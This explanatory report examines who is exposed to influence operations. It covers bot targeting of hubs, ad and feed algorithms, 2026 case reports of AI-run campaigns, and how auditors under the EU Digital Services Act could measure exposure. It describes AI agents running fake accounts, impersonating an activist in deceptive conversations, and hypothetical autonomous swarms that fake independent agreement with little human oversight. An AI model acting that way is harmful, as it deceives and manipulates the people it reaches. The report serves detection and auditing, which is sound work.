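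It is much harder to tell whether these users influenced one another. If two friends read the same news site and both share an article, the method counts the second as influenced by the first, even if the second found the article independently. The comparison between friends has the same problem. Their rates could be similar because they influence each other, became friends because of similar interests, or noticed the same events. An experiment could separate these explanations by randomly hiding some friends' posts and checking whether users still shared the links. In *Why Your Friends May Be More Susceptible to Influence Than You Are*, Cohen says the team is now studying how susceptibility changes over time, which could show whether users become more like their friends or were already similar when they met.

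The study also provides little evidence about the network's periphery. It included only users who had shared at least ten links in a year and had at least one two-way interaction with another such user. In the election data, about 7% of the users who had shared enough links had such an interaction. Sharing a link also does not necessarily mean believing it, since some people share links to criticize them.

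### Did automated accounts aim at hubs?

Research suggests that bots in the 2010s often tried to attract the attention of hubs. *The spread of low-credibility content by social bots* (Shao, Ciampaglia and colleagues, 2018) analysed nearly 14 million tweets from 2016 and 2017 that linked to unreliable sources. Among accounts that shared the most viral articles, those that looked most automated tended to mention or reply to users with more followers. One account mentioned Donald Trump in 19 tweets that all linked to the same false claim about illegal votes.

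*Bots increase exposure to negative and inflammatory content in online social systems* (2018) describes a similar pattern, in which bots were at the edge of the network but directed most of their activity at highly connected people. *A new sociology of humans and machines* (2024), a review of such research, reports that 19% of interactions went from bots to humans and only 3% from humans to bots.

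Such targeting exposes hubs directly, but their followers only if the hubs pass the message on. Twitter at the time showed a reply to the person addressed and to people who followed both accounts. A bot with few followers could therefore send a celebrity many messages that almost nobody else saw. These studies count messages sent, so they do not show whether the hubs read them.

*Quantifying the Vulnerabilities of the Online Public Square to Adversarial Manipulation Tactics* (2019) used a simulation to test whether bots would do more damage by targeting hubs, the accounts with many followers. Once bots had gained enough human followers, targeting hubs reduced the overall quality of information less than gaining followers at random. More low-quality content collected among the hubs, but fewer people with small followings followed the bots. Hubs would therefore bear more of the burden under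 this strategy if the burden is measured by repeated exposure.

The evidence on bots depends on detecting them correctly. Shao and colleagues used Botometer, a bot-detection tool, and estimated that 33% of the most active spreaders were bots. Baribi-Bartov and colleagues used a newer version and checked a sample of high-scoring accounts by hand. If the scores had been accurate, at least 70% of these accounts would have been bots, but only about 7% of the supersharers among them seemed automated. This shows that a high score can be a poor guide to whether an account is automated. It does not refute the earlier study, because the panel consisted of accounts matched to voter records, which probably excluded most real bots.

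*Design and analysis of tweet-based election models* (2023) mentions tentative evidence that verified accounts played a stronger role than bots during contentious political events. The bots in these studies mostly posted links and retweeted, so their targets are weak evidence of whom AI agents that can hold a conversation would target.

### How advertising systems change the audience

Advertisers choose a target audience, but the platform decides who within it sees the advertisement, partly by predicting who will respond. *Ad Delivery Algorithms* (2019) tested this with more than $13,000 of political advertisements on Facebook. When targeting, budget and competition were the same, changing an advertisement's content significantly changed which users received it. Neutral advertisements that ran at the same time reached a fairly balanced audience that was 47% Democrats.

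The researchers also ran advertisements that looked identical to users but that Facebook's system could tell apart. The audiences still differed, so users' reactions alone could not have caused the difference. Facebook must have partly decided beforehand who would be interested. An AI that wrote several versions of a message might therefore change who received it without deciding whom to target.

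*Gender-based discrepancies in the algorithmic delivery of political ads on social media* (Bär, Corso and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 110,000 Facebook and Instagram advertisements from the 2024 European elections, across 25 countries. Among advertisements that did not target by gender, the male share of viewers minus the female share was 6.2 percentage points higher for populist parties than for other parties, after adjusting for content, timing, competition, age targeting and country.

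Because the measure subtracts one share from the other, a gap of 6.2 points means about three more men in every hundred viewers. If a typical advertisement's audience was 54% male, a comparable populist advertisement's audience would have been about 57% male. Without these adjustments, populist advertisements reached far more men than women in Germany and Sweden, but more women than men in Estonia. The researchers compared existing advertisements rather than running an experiment, so other differences between the parties' campaigns could explain part of the gap.

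Advertising systems can also direct harmful messages to particular groups. *Problematic Advertising and its Disparate Exposure on Facebook* (2023) found that Facebook showed clickbait and scam advertisements more often to older members of a user panel. Limiting advertisers' targeting options may not prevent this. *On the Use of Proxies in Political Ad Targeting* (2024) points out that such limits give the platform more power over who sees an advertisement, and that delivery can be skewed even when the advertiser selects a balanced audience.

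### How feeds change the audience

Feed algorithms have a similar effect on ordinary posts, but the accounts a person follows may matter more. *The Role of Follow Networks and Twitter's Content Recommender on Partisan Skew* (Duskin, Schafer and colleagues, 2025) used 18 test accounts to compare Twitter's algorithmic feed with its chronological one during the 2022 US midterm elections. The best predictor of a feed's political leaning was the leaning of the accounts that the test account followed. The algorithm shifted feeds slightly to the right for every group. It also showed more tweets about election rumours to right-leaning and neutral accounts. The test accounts never liked or shared anything, so the study does not show how the feed would have adapted to a person's reactions.

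*Auditing Political Exposure Bias* (2024) used 120 test accounts on X (formerly Twitter) during the 2024 US presidential election. The algorithm showed left- and right-leaning accounts more from their own side and less from the other. Even accounts that followed nobody, and so were as isolated as possible in the network of follows, received political posts, and their feeds leaned right by default.

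A smaller audit found a comparable skew in Germany. *Political Biases on X before the 2025 German Federal Election* (2025) reports that the default feeds of two test accounts contained more posts from the far-right AfD than from any other party. This may be because the algorithm favours posts with many likes and retweets. If so, an operation could gain exposure by writing posts that attract reactions, even without choosing whom to reach.

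Algorithms can also affect later exposure by changing whom people follow. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned 4,965 American users to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. The algorithm promoted conservative posts and showed fewer posts from traditional media. Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one made users' views on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations more conservative. About 11.7% of those who switched followed a conservative account at the end, compared with 8.0% of those who kept the chronological feed.

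Turning the algorithm off had no comparable effect. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that its influence continues because people keep following the accounts they found through it. If an influence operation's posts led people to follow other accounts that often relayed its messages, removing the operation's own accounts would not fully reverse the change in what those people see.

### Which expectation fits the records

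The records best support the expectation that exposure is concentrated in like-minded communities. They do not show that it falls on the people who are easiest to persuade. In 2016, much of it fell on strong Republicans, who needed little persuading. One simple explanation is that people tend to pass on messages they agree with to followers who also agree. An AI campaign that measured changes of opinion might avoid contacting people who already agreed with its message, but they could still receive many of its messages from one another.

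The evidence about hubs is weaker because Eady and colleagues did not report exposure by number of ties. Following many accounts increases potential exposure to every kind of post, but the most exposed 1% of the sample received 70% of the Russian posts, compared with only 24% of posts from national news media and 37% of those from politicians. The number of accounts people followed is therefore unlikely to explain all of the concentration, and which accounts they followed must have mattered too. The studies of bots support the idea that hubs attract direct contact, but not that hubs received most of the exposure.

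A large operation might reach nearly everyone, as the 63% figure suggests, but the records show no sign of nearly equal exposure and little evidence that isolated people received the most. An operation that depends on retweets will usually miss people who follow few accounts, although a recommendation algorithm can still reach them. The operations in these records relied heavily on other people to spread their messages, so the records cannot show whether people on the periphery would remain less exposed if AI agents contacted people directly.

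## Case reports: what is known about AI-run campaigns

In September and October 2026, journalists and AI developers described more than a dozen influence operations that used AI. Their reports usually name a suspected operator and explain how it used AI, but contain little information about the people who received its messages.

The most automated campaigns came to light in September. The Jerusalem Post's *NYT: State-backed, private groups used AI agents to manipulate online discourse* (2026) summarizes a New York Times investigation that traced them to state-backed groups in Iran and China and to two private Israeli firms. The operators built agents, which are programs that can operate software and complete tasks on their own, using Chinese AI models that anyone can download and modify. Hundreds of these agents opened fake accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok and posted false claims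 about politics and current events. US officials said the agents handled every stage of the campaigns, according to *Iran, China use AI to sway social apps* (2026), which also describes the results as crude.

In October, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described two operations that hid behind apparently independent people or organizations. "Dark Clark", run from Russia, controlled a research centre in Latin America through an invented leader called Mia Clark. "Bogus Bylines", run from Iran, pitched articles to news outlets under the names of seven invented journalists. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, covers nine more operations.

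The first four rows of the table cover the agent-run and "false front" campaigns, and the other nine come from Anthropic. The categories are from the Breakout Scale, which rates how far an operation spreads, from 1 (a single community on one platform) to 6.

| Operation and suspected operator | What AI did | Selection by network position | Reported reach | Recipients described |
|---|---|---|---|---|
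| Agent-run accounts, groups in Iran and China | Opened accounts, wrote posts, coordinated messages | None reported | No audience figures | No |
| About 1,000 agent-run accounts, the Israeli company IntelEye | Commented on posts | None reported | "Not very successful", by the company's account | No |
| Dark Clark, Russia | Internal reports, fake documents, audio scripts | None reported | Category 5 | Only some schools |
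| Bogus Bylines, Iran | Edited articles, wrote pitches and comments | None reported, though editors were the first contacts | Category 4 | Outlets, but not readers |
| Radio campaign in the Central African Republic, a Russian-speaking operator | Scripts, posts, staff assessments | None reported | Category 4 | Only as radio listeners |
| About 70 fake news sites, a French advertising agency | Wrote and rewrote articles | None reported; chosen by country and politics | Category 2 | No |
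| Malaysian election platform, a Turkish technology company | Built systems for targeting voters and running accounts | None reported; chosen by constituency | Category 2 | Intended voters only |
| Russian state media, four individual users | Translated, edited and wrote news | None reported | About 2,000 views for one post; at least one broadcast | No |
| Three Iranian state institutions | Plans, manuals, personas, lists of targets | None reported; some targets chosen by role | Category 3 | Only the channels |
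| Fake news in Bangladesh, one operator | Wrote stories in fixed batches | None reported; aimed at rural party supporters | Category 3 | Intended audience only |
| Impersonation of an activist, a network linked to an exiled Iranian opposition group | Held conversations, profiled people | Yes, the activist's contacts | Category 2 | Partly |
| Political posts in Kenya, one operator | Wrote posts in batches of 50 | None reported | Category 1 | No real audience found |
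| Campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood, officials of the United Arab Emirates | Testimony, briefings, dossiers | None reported; some targets chosen by office | Category 3 | Intended targets only |

IntelEye disputes that it belongs on such a list. Its co-founder said the company was doing defensive research and did not run influence campaigns. The New York Times found that IntelEye's accounts had posted both for and against Israel's prime minister before an election.

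### AI that writes and AI that selects

Early cases mostly used AI for writing. The Observatory on Social Media's *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet* (2023) describes more than a thousand fake Twitter accounts that posted text written by ChatGPT and replied to and retweeted one another. OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024) found that the company's models had not significantly increased the audience of the operations it had stopped. OpenAI's investigator Ben Nimmo told Michigan Public (2024) that AI did not help operators with their main problem, getting their content in front of people in a credible way.

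Most of the 2026 operations fit this description. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) notes that the Dark Clark operators mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to an unknown superior. Local employees, who apparently did not know they were working for Russians, produced much of the research centre's published work. The French agency's network published at least 8,913 articles, or about 127 per site, but most of the articles Anthropic identified drew little visible engagement.

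AI started to affect the choice of audience in a commercial operation that Anthropic revealed in 2025. Claude wrote for the fake accounts and determined when they would comment on, like or share other people's posts. Candid.Technology reports that the operators kept a record of each persona's past engagement and ran at least four campaigns this way. The people who wrote those posts would have been exposed directly, and their followers might have seen the comments.

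The Malaysian platform used census and electoral data and millions of voter records to plan messages for all 222 parliamentary constituencies, focusing on divisions over race, religion and royalty. Such targeting could concentrate exposure in particular communities without favouring people with many social ties. Anthropic found no evidence that the campaign had spread into real communities, so the plan shows only who was meant to receive the messages.

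Network position clearly mattered in only one of the 13 operations. The operators had Claude study about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist and then hold political conversations with the activist's contacts, who apparently did not know AI was involved. The operators also sent a false news headline to more than 30 contacts at once. They chose these people for their tie to the activist. Anthropic does not report how many other ties the contacts had or whether they passed the headline on. The same operators collected material from more than 500 social media channels to profile people inside Iran, but grouped them by traits such as city, age, occupation and arrest history.

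AI has done more to select people in surveillance, which Anthropic covers separately. In one case, an operator apparently working for the Chinese government used Claude to analyse conversations from more than 100 WhatsApp groups and dozens of Telegram channels. The aim was to find people in Syria who might have access to Uyghur armed units and could become paid informants. Claude mapped networks, profiled individuals and scored how approachable they seemed. A good candidate needed ties to the units but did not need to be popular, much like Heather in the kite network, who connects the cluster to the tail. The operator wanted to recruit people rather than persuade them, but an influence operation could choose people in a similar way.

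In another surveillance case, an Iranian unit used Claude to analyse hundreds of thousands of posts and chose 39 opposition accounts to monitor. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, says in Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) that AI is making surveillance cheaper rather than changing whom governments target. If the same holds for influence operations, AI would further expose the dissidents and diaspora communities that governments already target.

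### Reach without recipients

OpenAI rated Dark Clark a Category 5 operation, higher than any it had disrupted before. The rating relied on fact-checks and official denials, according to *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western media* (Johnson, 2026). In May 2026, for example, the operators released a fake recording of a Bolivian water company employee claiming that the government was about to cut off water to La Paz, and the government publicly denied it. A denial shows that officials had heard the claim and thought it worth answering, but not how many other people had heard it or who they were. It can also introduce the claim to people who had missed it.

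Schools are the only recipients that accounts of Dark Clark describe in any detail. Lautman (2026) reports in *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network* that the operators tricked schools into holding events that the campaign could use as anti-Ukrainian propaganda. The people at those events may therefore have been material for the campaign as much as its audience.

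The Bogus Bylines operation reached the public through editors. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that about a dozen outlets published or republished nearly 100 of the operation's articles. One outlet had almost 2 million Facebook followers, though follower numbers give only a rough idea of how many people might have seen an article. The operation's own comments on social media drew few likes, views or replies. In effect, the editors were unwitting seeds, and their readers received relayed exposure.

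Anthropic likewise found that operations reached the most real people when state media distributed their content. In the Central African Republic, a radio station broadcast the campaign's material daily. Radio can reach people with few or no ties on social media. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, cite an estimate that 36% of people in the Africa region used the internet in 2025, and a survey showing that radio was the most widely used news source across 38 African countries. They expect online campaigns there to reach a connected minority first, including journalists, politicians and teachers. Other people would then hear the claims on the radio or from acquaintances, often without the clues that might have shown the source was fake, and online corrections might never reach them.

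In these cases, exposure depended heavily on organizations that already had an audience, such as radio stations and news sites. These organizations work as hubs, but the operators did not need AI to find them.

The Breakout Scale also gives little information about how exposure is divided among people. Anthropic put the impersonation of the activist in Category 2 and the Bangladeshi fake news in Category 3, because videos matching the fake news appeared on several channels and platforms. But the activist's contacts had personal conversations with someone they thought they knew. Sending 50 messages each to 30 people produces the same total as sending one each to 1,500 people, but places a much heavier burden on each recipient.

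Some measures of reach include artificial views or fake followers. The Malaysian platform let users set how many artificial views a target should receive, and one request was for a million views on the prime minister's account. Some of the accounts following the French agency's network were also fake. Reports on other operations give only follower counts. The Burke Institute campaign, another Russian operation that OpenAI exposed in 2026, had 10,000 to 20,000 followers per channel, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI considered its audiences relatively small.

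### The argument about AI swarms

Schroeder and colleagues argue that future operations could depend much less on existing audiences. They define a malicious AI swarm as a group of agents that keep lasting identities and memories, coordinate towards shared goals, adapt to people's reactions and work across platforms with little human oversight. Such agents could map a network's communities, join them and win followers. Over time, several agents could express the same opinion in different ways. Other members might mistake this for independent agreement and change their views to match, since people pay attention to what their peers seem to think.

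If this worked, members of the chosen communities would be directly exposed to many messages that looked like ordinary conversation. It could also weaken the protection that isolated people have against complex contagion. If Jane in the kite network mistook an agent for a friend, that agent could be the second contact she needed to join the protest. Hubs might still receive more copies, but having few ties would no longer keep the campaign from reaching her.

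Schroeder and colleagues suggest that these harms would be more likely on platforms that reward coordinated messages and engagement, and less likely if people moved to smaller communities or relied more on verified news outlets. They also suggest that a flood of AI posts might lead users and ranking algorithms to favour celebrities, politicians and major brands. Attention could then shift towards these hubs even if the agents worked from the periphery.

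In October 2026, Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues stated that there was no clear evidence of fully autonomous swarms conducting influence operations at scale. This is a qualification of the original argument rather than a rebuttal, since two people, Daniel Thilo Schroeder and Jonas Kunst, worked on both papers. The later paper divides AI-enabled operations into four levels:

1. People use AI to write, translate or vary messages.
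2. People direct a set of coordinated fake personas.
3. Agents change messages or targets in response to reactions, with less supervision.
4. Agents also revise the campaign's intermediate goals and redistribute tasks among themselves.

Most of the operations in the table belong to the first two levels. The campaigns linked to Iran, China and the Israeli firms are harder to place. Their agents worked with little supervision, but the published accounts do not show whether they changed their targets when people responded. An August 2026 report by Meta, quoted in The Jerusalem Post, describes automated systems closer to the third level, which can "produce, adapt, and distribute content" with minimal human involvement. Choosing new people to contact is a separate ability, though, and it would affect who is exposed more directly than adapting content would.

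Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues think operations that combine people and AI are the more immediate risk. People would provide local knowledge, access to accounts and credibility, while AI would provide volume and translation. Exposure would then depend partly on who already follows or trusts those people. A China-linked operation described in OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* tried something similar when it messaged a YouTuber who might have relayed its claims. OpenAI found no evidence that the operation had spread meaningfully beyond its own activity.

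DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, accepts that AI can increase both the quantity and quality of influence campaigns but says their effect on public opinion remains in question. In the experiment by Velez and colleagues, eight weeks of covert persuasion had a small effect, which gives some support to this caution. But a campaign that fails to persuade might send more messages, which would increase exposure.

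### Which operations become known

The published cases are not a representative sample. Anthropic selected the most notable and novel misuse it had found, and undetected operations go unreported. Some types of operation are probably also easier to find than others. Suppose ten operations post in public and ten write privately to a few hundred chosen people each. If investigators find eight of the public operations and two of the private ones, public operations will seem four times as common. Most of the missed operations would be private ones, in which AI might do the most to select people.

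Developers and platforms also see different parts of an operation. An AI developer can read the prompts in which an operator plans a campaign, writes messages or sorts possible targets. Anthropic says it cannot see an operation once it is live, so it relies on public information and other companies' data to learn what happened next. A platform has records of who received the posts but may not know that AI wrote them or why the operator chose those recipients. When operators run downloadable models on their own computers, as they could for the agent-run campaigns, the developer may have no prompts to examine.

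One developer may see only part of an operator's work with AI. OpenAI (2025) linked its own "A2Z" case to the commercial operation that Anthropic had exposed. In 2026, a tip from OpenAI helped Anthropic find the Kenyan operation. Anthropic also linked its Central African case to Politology, a successor to part of Russia's Wagner Group, and OpenAI found signs that Dark Clark was connected to the same organization. Operations that look separate in two companies' reports may therefore have shared staff, targets or audiences.

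Early detection can make AI campaigns look less capable than they are. Anthropic stopped several operations before they could build an audience, so their low reach does not show what they would have achieved if left alone. Operators' own figures may overstate reach, since operators have reason to impress clients and superiors. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) revisits a Russian operation whose reach the company had rated based partly on partnerships that later appeared to be fictional.

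The *IO Factory* simulator links each exposure to the recipient's place in the network, but no report on a real operation does. None of these reports provides both the operator's list of targets and the platform's delivery records for the same campaign, which an investigator would need to find out whether AI had directed messages towards hubs, isolated people or particular communities.

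## Auditing who was exposed

An auditor with a platform's delivery records can work out who received a campaign's messages, even without the operator's list of targets. The procedure below measures exposure whether people or AI ran the campaign.

### Deciding what counts as an exposure

An audit should count the posts that people encounter, as *IO Factory* does, rather than every post available in their feeds. On a real platform, the closest practical equivalent is usually an impression, which is one appearance of a message on one person's screen. The auditor should state how long a message had to stay on screen to count, because a post scrolled past quickly is a weaker exposure than one that stays for ten seconds.

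Someone who sees the same post three times has three impressions but has seen only one message. An audit should report both figures, because repetition is part of the burden. The auditor should count conversations with AI agents separately and record their number and length, because 40 private messages between an agent and one person could count as 40 exposures or one.

The audit also needs a rule for altered copies. Reposts are easy to trace, but people also paraphrase claims and share screenshots. Counting only exact copies and reposts gives a firm minimum. Including paraphrases raises the figure but makes it less certain, because two people can make the same claim independently.

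### Attributing the accounts

A mistake about one busy account can matter more than mistakes about hundreds of minor ones. In the 2016 Twitter data, Eady and colleagues found that 1% of the Russian accounts produced 89% of the Russian posts in people's feeds. Lists of accounts also change. Twitter later identified more Russian accounts but did not update its published count of views, so that count is probably much too low.

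An auditor can deal with this by grading accounts according to the evidence against them, then running the calculation once with only the confirmed accounts and again with the probable ones included. If the two runs give different results for which group received the most, the audit has not settled the question.

How investigators found the accounts can also bias the result. If they searched mainly in one community, they will have found mostly accounts active there, and that community will look more exposed than it was. The auditor should describe the search and finalize the list of accounts before looking at who received the posts.

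### Collecting the impressions

Platform logs are the most complete source, since a platform can record what it showed each user. But they cover only that platform, and outsiders have to trust the company's account of what the logs contain.

In data donation, people give researchers a copy of their own records. It captures real feeds and ties, but volunteers may differ from everyone else, and a downloaded file may list what a person posted and liked but not everything they saw. Software that records a volunteer's feed can fill that gap from the day they install it, but it can't recover what they saw during an earlier campaign.

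Test accounts are accounts that researchers create and control. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *Platforms' Research API Data Access*, used one on Instagram during the 2024 US election and one on TikTok during the 2025 German election. Their software saved more than 4,000 posts as the platforms recommended them, so later deletions could not affect the record. The method also avoids collecting real people's feeds. But a test account has no friends, so it can show what an algorithm recommends to a certain kind of user but shows very little about what people share with one another.

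Each method covers a gap in another. In a keynote, Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German social science institute, recommended combining them. Bruns (2026) summarized the keynote in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*.

### Separating direct from relayed exposure

For every impression, the auditor needs to know who received the message, when it arrived, which account first posted it and who, if anyone, passed it on. If a recommendation algorithm puts the campaign's own post in someone's feed, the impression still counts as direct.

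Exposure is harder to classify as direct or social when the algorithm shows someone a post because a friend liked it, as happened with some of the Russian posts on Facebook. Calling this exposure purely direct would understate the role of social ties. It is safest to report these impressions separately and show whether the conclusions change when they are counted as direct or as social.

### Comparing groups and network positions

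Three measures describe how exposure falls across a population. They should be calculated separately for direct and relayed impressions, and then for the total.

exposure per person in group g = E_g / N_g

group g's share of exposure = E_g / E

exposure concentration = E_top / E

Here E_g is the number of impressions that group g received, E is the number that the whole population received, and E_top is the number that the most exposed part of the population received, such as the top 1%. N_g is the number of people in group g. The auditor ranks people by the impressions they received, not by their number of ties.

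Suppose a population has 1,000 hubs and 9,000 other people. A campaign contacts 5% of each group directly, and people then pass its messages on.

| | Hubs | Others | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |
| Contacted directly | 50 (5%) | 450 (5%) | 500 (5%) |
| Relayed impressions | 8,000 | 12,000 | 20,000 |
| Relayed impressions per person | 8 | 1.33 | 2 |
| Share of relayed impressions | 40% | 60% | 100% |

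As in the examples from Du and colleagues, equal access does not produce equal exposure. The average hub receives six times as many relayed messages as the average non-hub, but non-hubs receive most of the relayed messages overall because there are nine times as many of them. To protect the most exposed people, a platform would look at the average per person. If it wanted to place a correction wherever the message had appeared, most of the corrections would go to non-hubs.

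These totals do not measure how concentrated the exposure is. Since hubs are a tenth of the population, the most exposed tenth must receive at least 40% of the relayed impressions, but the figure could be much higher. If 100 hubs receive 71 impressions each and the other 900 receive one each, the average for hubs is still 8, but the typical hub receives fewer impressions than the average non-hub. An audit should therefore report the median and the spread within each group as well as the average.

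The definition of a hub also affects the answer, so dividing people into tenths by number of ties is better than using a single cut-off. On platforms with one-way ties, the auditor should make separate comparisons for the number of followers a person has and the number of accounts they follow. The auditor should also use ties from before the campaign and exclude the campaign's own accounts. Otherwise, a person befriended by fifty fake accounts would look like a hub, and the campaign would appear to have targeted well-connected people when it had created the connections itself.

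### Choosing a baseline

Hubs may see more posts of every kind. Suppose that during the campaign the average hub saw 2,000 posts and the average person outside the group saw 500. The relayed messages would make up 0.4% of what hubs saw and 0.27% of what the others saw. Hubs received six times as many of these messages, but the campaign's share of their feeds would be only 1.5 times as large.

The number of messages matters if each one does some harm, while the proportion shows whether the campaign reached hubs more than their ordinary use of the platform would explain. Auditors could also compare exposure to the campaign with exposure to other political content, as Eady and colleagues did, to see whether an unequal pattern is specific to the campaign.

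None of these baselines shows what AI targeting added. To measure that, the auditor would need to know who would have received the messages if the campaign had chosen its contacts another way, such as at random. A lawful campaign could find out by letting AI choose half of its contacts and drawing the other half at random, preferably in separate communities so that messages don't spread between the halves. For a covert operation, the auditor could only simulate random contacts on the same network, and the result would depend on the simulation's assumptions about how people pass messages on.

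### When a sample misses the most exposed people

An outside researcher usually has data on a sample of people, which can fail badly when exposure is concentrated. If 1% of users receive most of the exposures, the chance that a random sample of 200 contains none of them is:

(1 − 0.01)²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13

So about 13% of such samples would include no one from this 1%. Suppose the 1% receives 70% of the exposures, as in the 2016 Twitter data, and that exposure is equal within the 1% and equal among everyone else. A sample with none of them would then underestimate average exposure by about 70%. A sample with four of them, twice the expected number, would overestimate it by about 70%, and about 14% of samples would include four or more.

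The usual margin of error does not reveal the first mistake. If the sample includes none of the heavily exposed people, everyone in it has similar exposure, so the estimate looks precise. Reducing the chance of including none of them to 1% requires a sample of 459 people, and even that would contain only four or five of them on average, too few to describe them well.

Oversampling means including more people from a group likely to be heavily exposed, then giving each of them less weight in the estimate. In the population above, an auditor could sample 100 hubs and 100 others. Each sampled hub would stand for 10 people, and each of the others for 90. If the 100 most exposed people were all hubs, this sample would almost always include at least one of them. But if none of them were hubs, it would miss them all about a third of the time, much more often than a simple random sample of the same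 size. Oversampling by number of ties therefore works well only if the auditor is right about who received the messages.

Sampling people's contacts can also help an auditor reach central accounts, because of the friendship paradox. *Friends as Sensors* (Angermaier, Lasser and colleagues, 2026) compared about 27 million tweets from random users with 31 million from the accounts those users retweeted. The retweeted accounts had about 175 times as many views on average. Between June and October 2024, views per tweet of right-leaning news links rose about 2.5-fold for the retweeted accounts, with no such rise in the random sample. The finding is exploratory, but it shows that a random sample can miss a change that affects widely seen accounts.

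The method finds people whose posts many others see, but these people may not see many posts themselves. It is therefore better for finding the accounts that relay a campaign than for estimating who receives it. It could still help an auditor save evidence in time, since links to rated news outlets appeared among the retweeted accounts a median of 70 minutes earlier.

Complete logs remove sampling error but not all uncertainty. If one celebrity's repost produced 5,000 of the 8,000 impressions among hubs, most of the hubs' extra exposure came from one person's decision. The audit is still accurate for that campaign but is weak evidence about exposure in the next one.

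### Deleted posts, missing ties and private messages

Platforms offer researchers automated access to public posts through research APIs, but these leave out much of what users see. Bekavac and Mayer could retrieve about 75% of the posts that TikTok had shown their test account, and about 50% for Instagram. Much of the Instagram gap came from a rule that excluded accounts with fewer than 25,000 followers. Meta has since lowered the minimum to 100, which would have excluded 2.5% of the posts in Bekavac and Mayer's sample. Neither company's research API provides live streams or the short-lived posts called stories.

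Deletion is a greater problem for an audit of an influence operation, because platforms remove the accounts they detect. By early March 2025, only 54% of the political posts that TikTok had shown the test account were still online, compared with 79% of the other posts. Many of the missing posts had already reached large audiences. Meta and TikTok also require researchers to delete their copies of posts that are no longer available. A researcher who followed those rules could lose the evidence just as the platform announced it had found an operation. A platform could prevent this by preserving the posts and their delivery records for auditors before removing the accounts.

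An audit of current users also misses people who have left the platform. If harassment drives journalists to close their accounts, the audit will leave out some of the people the campaign burdened most.

Missing ties affect some measures more than others. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 hubs look like ordinary users because many of their ties are private or on another platform, and these 200 are as exposed as the average hub. The remaining 800 hubs still receive 8 relayed impressions each, and everyone else appears to receive 1.48 instead of 1.33. The gap per person hardly changes, but the share of exposure outside the hubs appears to rise from 60% to 68%. The error would be larger if the hidden hubs were the most exposed ones.

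Private messages could reduce the gap between hubs and others. If everyone also received one relayed copy in a private chat, hubs would have 9 and the others 2.33, so the ratio would fall from 6 to less than 4. On services with end-to-end encryption, even the company cannot read the messages. Surveys and donated chats can give a rough idea of how common such messages are, but people forget what they received and may not want to share it.

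When an auditor knows roughly how many impressions are missing but not who received them, giving a range is more honest than assuming the missing impressions resemble the rest. If another 5,000 relayed impressions are missing from the example, the hubs' share could be anywhere from 32%, if none of them went to hubs, to 52%, if all of them did.

### What each party can see

No single party usually has everything that an audit needs.

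| Party | Can often see | Usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Platform | Impressions, reposts and ties on its own service | How the operator chose people; exposure elsewhere |
| AI developer | Prompts, drafts and target lists that pass through its models | Who received the messages; work on models the operator runs itself |
| Regulator | Records it has the legal power to demand | Data that nobody kept; companies outside its jurisdiction |
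| Outside researcher | Public posts, donated data and the feeds of test accounts | Most people's impressions and private ties |

Suppose an AI developer finds a list of a campaign's 5,000 intended targets, and a platform has a list of the 3,000 people who received the messages. Comparing the lists would show how many targets the campaign missed and how many other people it reached. The companies could match the names in a secure system and publish only the totals for each part of the network.

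A regulator is well placed to require this if it has authority over both companies. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) lets authorities request data from the largest platforms (van de Kerkhof, 2025, *Unpacking the EU’s Digital Services Act Delegated Regulation on Data Access*). It also requires those platforms to publish yearly risk assessments and outside audits. Scott and Jahangir, who built a searchable library of these documents, describe them as long and legalistic (2026, *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*). The documents can show how a company assesses and manages a risk, but they are no substitute for records of who received a campaign.

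The DSA has also begun to cover an AI developer's service. In August 2026, the European Commission added ChatGPT to its list of very large search engines and Reddit to its list of very large platforms, according to Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*. Telecompaper's *ChatGPT, Roblox, Reddit designated under EU's Digital Services Act* says they must meet the additional duties by the end of December 2026. If a campaign used ChatGPT to reach people on a large platform, an auditor might then, in principle, seek records from both services. It is less clear how much of ChatGPT's data would be covered, because the designation treats it as a search engine.

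### Researcher access under Article 40

Article 40 of the DSA gives researchers two ways to obtain data from services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, a guide from the Irish regulator Coimisiún na Meán, explains both. Under Article 40(12), researchers apply directly to a company for data that is already public, such as posts. Under Article 40(4), researchers can request other data the company holds once a national regulator has vetted them. An exposure audit would normally need the second route, because the public can't see which posts appeared on each person's screen.

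Vetted researchers must belong to a research organization, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and protect the data. They must also show that the data is necessary and proportionate for studying a systemic risk in the EU, and they must publish their results free of charge. The regulator in the country where the platform is established makes the final decision. For most of the largest platforms, that country is Ireland.

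This route has been slow to produce data. The EU adopted the detailed rules in July 2025 and opened its application portal that October, according to *Puppets or partners?* (2026), a paper on propaganda that combines real people's accounts with AI. The European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026) reports that regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026. Bruns reports that, in mid-September, Weller said regulators had not yet approved any, so no auditor had obtained a platform's impression records this way by then.

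Auditing exposure is difficult partly because researchers have to specify data they have never seen. Platforms must publish catalogues of the data they hold, but Weller described the existing ones as superficial. *Puppets or partners?* proposes a compulsory minimum that would include data on coordination across a network. That would help identify a campaign's accounts, but an exposure audit would also need data on the recipients.

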